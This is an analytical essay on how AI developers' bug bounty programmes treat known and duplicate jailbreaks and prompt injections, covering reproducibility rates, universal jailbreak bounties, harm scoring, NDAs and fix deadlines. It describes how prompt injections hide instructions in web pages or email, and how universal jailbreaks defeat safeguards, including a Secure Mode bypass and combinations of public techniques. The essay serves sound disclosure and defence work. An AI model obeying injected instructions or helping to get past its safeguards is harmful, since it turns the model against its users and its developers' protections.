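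After a theft, a company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but patching the server won't stop stolen weights from working or make customers' conversations private again. Developers seem to understand the value of their models. Piao and colleagues found that nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction (stealing or reconstructing a model) accepted reports about it. Google explained that models "often include sensitive intellectual property", such as their weights.

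A made-up example shows how this affects the waiting period for published flaws. Suppose each day the server stays unpatched brings a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody steals weights worth $1 billion, for an expected loss of $10,000 a day. If a report on day 25 causes the developer to install the patch on day 26 instead of day 60, it prevents 34 days of expected losses, or $340,000. A report on day 40 that also leads to a patch the next day prevents $190,000, and one on day 55 prevents only $40,000. Yet under its rules, Anthropic is most likely to pay for the report on day 55.

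That isn't necessarily a mistake. On day 25 the developer has probably read about the flaw and started work on the patch, so most reports won't change anything. If only one report in 50 made a difference, the average report would be worth $6,800, less than a $10,000 bounty. By day 55 the developer is much more likely to have forgotten a server. If half of the reports made a difference then, the average report would be worth $20,000.

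Day 40 is the difficult case. If one report in ten made a difference by then, a report would be worth $19,000 on average, and refusing to pay $10,000 for it would be a mistake. If the server held nothing worth more than $1 million, the same report would be worth $19, and a 30-day wait would be reasonable.

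## Can known jailbreaks and prompt injections be rewarded in the same way?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its developer tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. So the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection.

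Nobody can point to a line of code that causes a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A developer can repair a faulty file check by rewriting it, but to stop a jailbreak, they have to retrain the model or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. Either one makes the jailbreak less likely to work, but rarely impossible, and similar jailbreaks may still get through. A developer can know about a type of jailbreak and block one wording of it but remain open to a hundred others, and it is hard to say whether each of those is a known flaw or a new one.

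### When are two prompts the same flaw?

Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt for children and tells its chatbot not to reveal that the prize is in the clock room. Tom asks which room to visit last, and the chatbot names the clock room. Mia asks which room to save for the end and gets the same answer. Raj asks for a route that covers the whole hunt, and the route ends in the clock room.

Bugcrowd's test counts one flaw for each repair. Blocking questions about the last room would stop Tom and Mia but not Raj, so there would be two flaws. Blocking every answer that mentions the clock room would stop all three, so there would be one flaw, but the chatbot could no longer give visitors directions to the clocks. If the museum retrains the chatbot to keep secrets better, Tom's question might stop working while Mia's still works one time in ten.

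So the number of bounties depends on which repair the museum chooses, and it may not have chosen one when the reports arrive. A museum that wanted to save money could announce a plan to retrain the chatbot, then close every report as a duplicate. Anthropic has similar freedom under its notice about Claude Code.

### Why Google and OpenAI mostly don't pay for jailbreaks

In its October 2023 criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks and issues it already knew about. It explained the exclusion of jailbreaks a year later in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google also found it hard to write rules for duplicate jailbreaks that fit its "first reporter wins" approach. And any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be impossible.

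These are good reasons not to promise a bounty for every jailbreak, but they don't rule out paying for a few dangerous ones from a fixed budget. Google said it would do something similar by giving selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to recognize duplicates. Grants pay for the work, so Google doesn't have to decide who found what first.

Google has treated prompt injection less consistently. Willison (2025) noted in November that the bounty page for Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, listed two kinds of prompt-injection attack as "known issues". Reports of these attacks earned nothing, although Google was still working on fixes. Yet CyberScoop reported that Google paid a bounty for a prompt injection in Antigravity that bypassed a protection called Secure Mode. The firm Pillar Security reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it 53 days later.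 Google probably paid because it could repair Secure Mode, whereas the known issues described whole types of attack.

OpenAI also prefers problems it can fix. On 25 March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers prompt injections against its agents but not jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It will consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with recommended fixes.

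Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reported that the programme also excludes issues that are "already widely known". The exclusion in OpenAI's announcement is narrower. Its example is a jailbreak that returns information anyone could find with a search engine, so the test is whether the model's answer is widely known, even if the jailbreak is new. An old jailbreak that revealed something dangerous could pass this test, though jailbreaks are out of scope anyway.

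*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and others, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that a developer might pay a bounty for information even if no fix was ready. This makes sense for jailbreaks, because a developer that can't stop one can still watch for people using it, restrict access to the model, or delay the next release. But the argument mainly supports paying the first person who reports a jailbreak, and anyone who reports it later would have to add new information.

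Critics doubt that developers do enough with what they learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee they'll act on a finding. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and got only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so both know the process well, but they also have an interest in changing it.

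They also dispute Google's view that jailbreaks need long-term work, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of them using a few examples. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 gives them some support, since it suggests that developers can stop a particular technique quickly. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

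### How often does an attack have to work?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a jailbreak may work one day and fail the next even if nobody has changed anything. Google says that when its staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works only once in a hundred tries. In that last case, staff who try it 100 times still have a 37% chance of never seeing it work. They would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

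OpenAI rewards a prompt injection from an outsider only if it works at least 50% of the time. An attack that works half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, so staff can quickly confirm that it is real. But an injection that works 10% of the time is still dangerous if the attacker puts it on a page that 1,000 agents read, because it would hijack about 100 of them.

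*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% bar far too high because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. The example doesn't quite fit, since OpenAI's bar applies to prompt injections and this programme excludes jailbreaks, but the objection is sound for injections. The post also quotes a more flexible OpenAI rule that accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that they weren't a fluke. It isn't clear whether this rule would cover a severe injection that works 30% of the time.

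According to the same post, the programme had rewarded only six flaws, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejected.

### Paying for a defined result

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, which is a single method of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Both companies have written sets of dangerous biology questions and pay researchers who get the model to answer them. The answers work rather like the flags in Google's kernelCTF, since a researcher proves the attack worked by producing something the safeguards should have blocked. The companies can confirm this without identifying the underlying flaw.

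OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 for five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000, up from $15,000 in its first version in August 2024. Researchers must apply to join these programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

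| Programme and date | Top reward | Can later finders earn it? | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $25,000 | No, only the first universal jailbreak | NDA on all prompts and findings |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 | No, only the first universal jailbreak | NDA on all prompts and findings |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | The announcement doesn't say | NDA |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | $35,000 | Yes, if the jailbreak is "novel" | NDA, even after a fix |

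OpenAI's April rule is the easiest to apply because, once somebody has won the $25,000, OpenAI doesn't have to compare later jailbreaks with the winning one. But a researcher who finds a different universal jailbreak a day later can't win the main prize, even if fixing the first jailbreak wouldn't stop hers. OpenAI may still pay a smaller award for partial success, but researchers would have little reason to keep looking after the first win.

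Anthropic's rule keeps her looking, but it brings back the question of duplicates, because the company has to decide what counts as novel and doesn't define the word. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Suppose there are ten such techniques and every combination of two or three works. That makes 45 pairs and 120 triples, or 165 universal jailbreaks. At $35,000 each, Anthropic would owe almost $5.8 million for combinations of techniques it already knew. If it refused to pay for any combination of known techniques, it might never hear about one that its classifiers miss.

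Anthropic says it wants to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks. But it promises money only for novel ones, so someone who reports that a public jailbreak still works presumably isn't paid.

The NDAs make it harder for outsiders to tell whether these companies treat repeat findings fairly. Participants in Anthropic's programme can't disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks. It says of its bounties for other AI flaws that "we buy bugs, not silence", though it requires researchers to give it time to fix a problem. Longpre and colleagues note that some flaws affect many developers' models at once. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the NDAs leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

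Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use it without signing an NDA, tell other developers about the jailbreak, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing, while researchers who are paid for a biology jailbreak aren't free to talk about it.

### A jailbreak bounty that pays for duplicates

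0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla runs for flaws in other companies' AI models, pays several people for the same jailbreak. Under its terms of 2 October 2026, the first person to report a low-severity flaw gets the full bounty, the second gets 50% and the third gets 20%. Anyone later gets only credit. For more serious flaws, people who report within seven days of the first submission split the bounty, much as in Mozilla's programme for Firefox.

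0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak. For a $500 low-severity jailbreak, 0DIN would pay at most $500 + $250 + $100 = $850. A dishonest finder with two friends could make an extra $350, which may not be worth the trouble, since everyone has to show government identification to get paid.

0DIN doesn't pay the second and third reporters of a flaw if someone has already published it or disclosed it to the model's developer. This excludes most flaws that would usually be called known. Read literally, the rule would also stop 0DIN from paying anyone who reports a jailbreak after 0DIN itself has contacted the developer, which it tries to do after reaching an agreement with the first researcher.

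To keep out trivial variations, 0DIN now requires a jailbreak to work across at least two of the boundaries it tests. In the museum example, Tom would have to show that his question also got the chatbot to reveal some other secret. The rule doesn't settle whether Tom and Mia found the same flaw, but it leaves 0DIN with fewer reports to check for duplicates.

### Paying for greater harm

A developer could pay for a new report on a known jailbreak if the report shows that the jailbreak can do more harm than the developer thought. Suppose Nora reports a method that gets a model to answer two of five forbidden questions, and Sam later improves it so that it answers all five. If the developer would pay $10,000 for two answers and $50,000 for five, it could pay Nora $10,000 and Sam the remaining $40,000.

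In general, each reporter gets v(new) − v(best so far), where v is what the developer would pay for that level of harm if nobody had reported the method before. The payments never total more than $50,000. Nora can't make extra money by reporting the method in stages or sharing it with friends, and if she holds back the stronger version, Sam may report it first. Microsoft's "differential" payments for better reports of ordinary flaws follow similar reasoning.

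The main difficulty is measuring harm. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for being easy to find, and Anthropic may raise the level further if a fix is unlikely soon. The scale therefore treats a jailbreak as more serious if it is known and unfixed, even though bounty programs usually pay less or nothing for such flaws.

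It would be safer to base payments on only the first two parts of the scale, because a researcher could raise a secret jailbreak's score on the whole scale by leaking it. The developer should also score the old and new versions on the same day, because Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that was alarming in January may add nothing in June if free models can do the same thing by then. Anthropic made this point about the Amazon report, after finding that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5.

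Random outputs let a researcher exaggerate the harm. Suppose Sam's method gets the model to answer each question 30% of the time, independently of the others. The model will answer all five in one run about 0.24% of the time. But if Sam runs the method 500 times, there is about a 70% chance that at least one run will get all five answers, and he can submit that one. The developer, rather than Sam, should run the method a fixed number of times and pay for the average result. The developer should also add some questions that Sam hasn't seen, since he could have tuned his prompt to the ones he was given.

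The developer can cheat too, by grading harshly. Anthropic uses an internal rubric that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both seem necessary if the size of a payment depends on the grade.

### Paying for defeating a repair

Developers could also pay someone for getting past a repair they thought had worked. Google's kernelCTF already pays for exploits that use known flaws and defeat its experimental mitigations. For a jailbreak, the developer would measure how often the original method worked before and after the repair, and how often the new version works.

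If a repair blocks 99% of attempts, somebody who repeats the old prompt 200 times still has an 87% chance of at least one success, despite having discovered nothing. A fairer test might require a new version of the prompt to succeed in at least 10 of 20 fresh runs. The old prompt would have practically no chance of passing.

A test with 20 runs can still give the wrong result near the threshold. A method that really works 40% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing. If the researcher can resubmit it five times with trivial changes, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 75%. The developer can prevent this by combining the results for all close variants, but it then has to decide which variants count as close.

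The more serious problem is that researchers could save jailbreaks for later. Suppose Nora finds three versions of a jailbreak. She could report one, wait for the developer to block it, then submit the second as a way around the fix, and later do the same with the third. Users would be exposed for longer, and the developer would pay three times for what she knew at the start. The developer could offer her a bonus for handing over every version she has, larger than the usual payment for getting around a fix. She would still be tempted to wait if she expected to collect that payment twice.

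Developers could avoid these payments by never claiming to have repaired anything. They could also stop a jailbreak by blocking so many requests that they block a lot of ordinary work too. Anyone testing a repair therefore needs to try harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Paying for missed deadlines

Finally, a developer could promise to pay if a reported jailbreak still works after, say, 90 days. The promise would have to cover one recorded method, because the developer can't sensibly promise to eliminate a whole type of jailbreak by then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a time limit on secrecy and published figures on how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks, though they don't propose this payment.

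Old jailbreaks often keep working for a long time. 0DIN runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. This suggests that Anthropic's defences are improving, though 0DIN had less time to test Fable 5. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how often a jailbreak had to succeed to count as working, and 0DIN sells a tool for this kind of testing.

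The developer has to state in advance how rarely a jailbreak must work to count as fixed. If the limit is 5%, one failed attempt on day 90 proves very little. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row, so the developer needs about 60 failures without a success to be reasonably confident that it has met the limit. It should also test reworded versions, or it could meet the deadline by blocking one exact sentence.

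A deadline would also encourage people to copy the jailbreak from social media if anyone who reported it on day 91 could collect the payment. It would be better to pay only the first person to report the method, or to send the money to a third party. But paying the first reporter gives her a reason not to help fix the flaw.

Developers could also avoid the deadline by replacing the model. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 biology programme on 23 April 2026 and stopped testing that model 95 days later, on 27 July. If the deadline applied only to models still in the programme, it would not have covered a jailbreak reported in May, because testing ended before the 90 days were up. The original deadline should still apply if the same method works on the new model.
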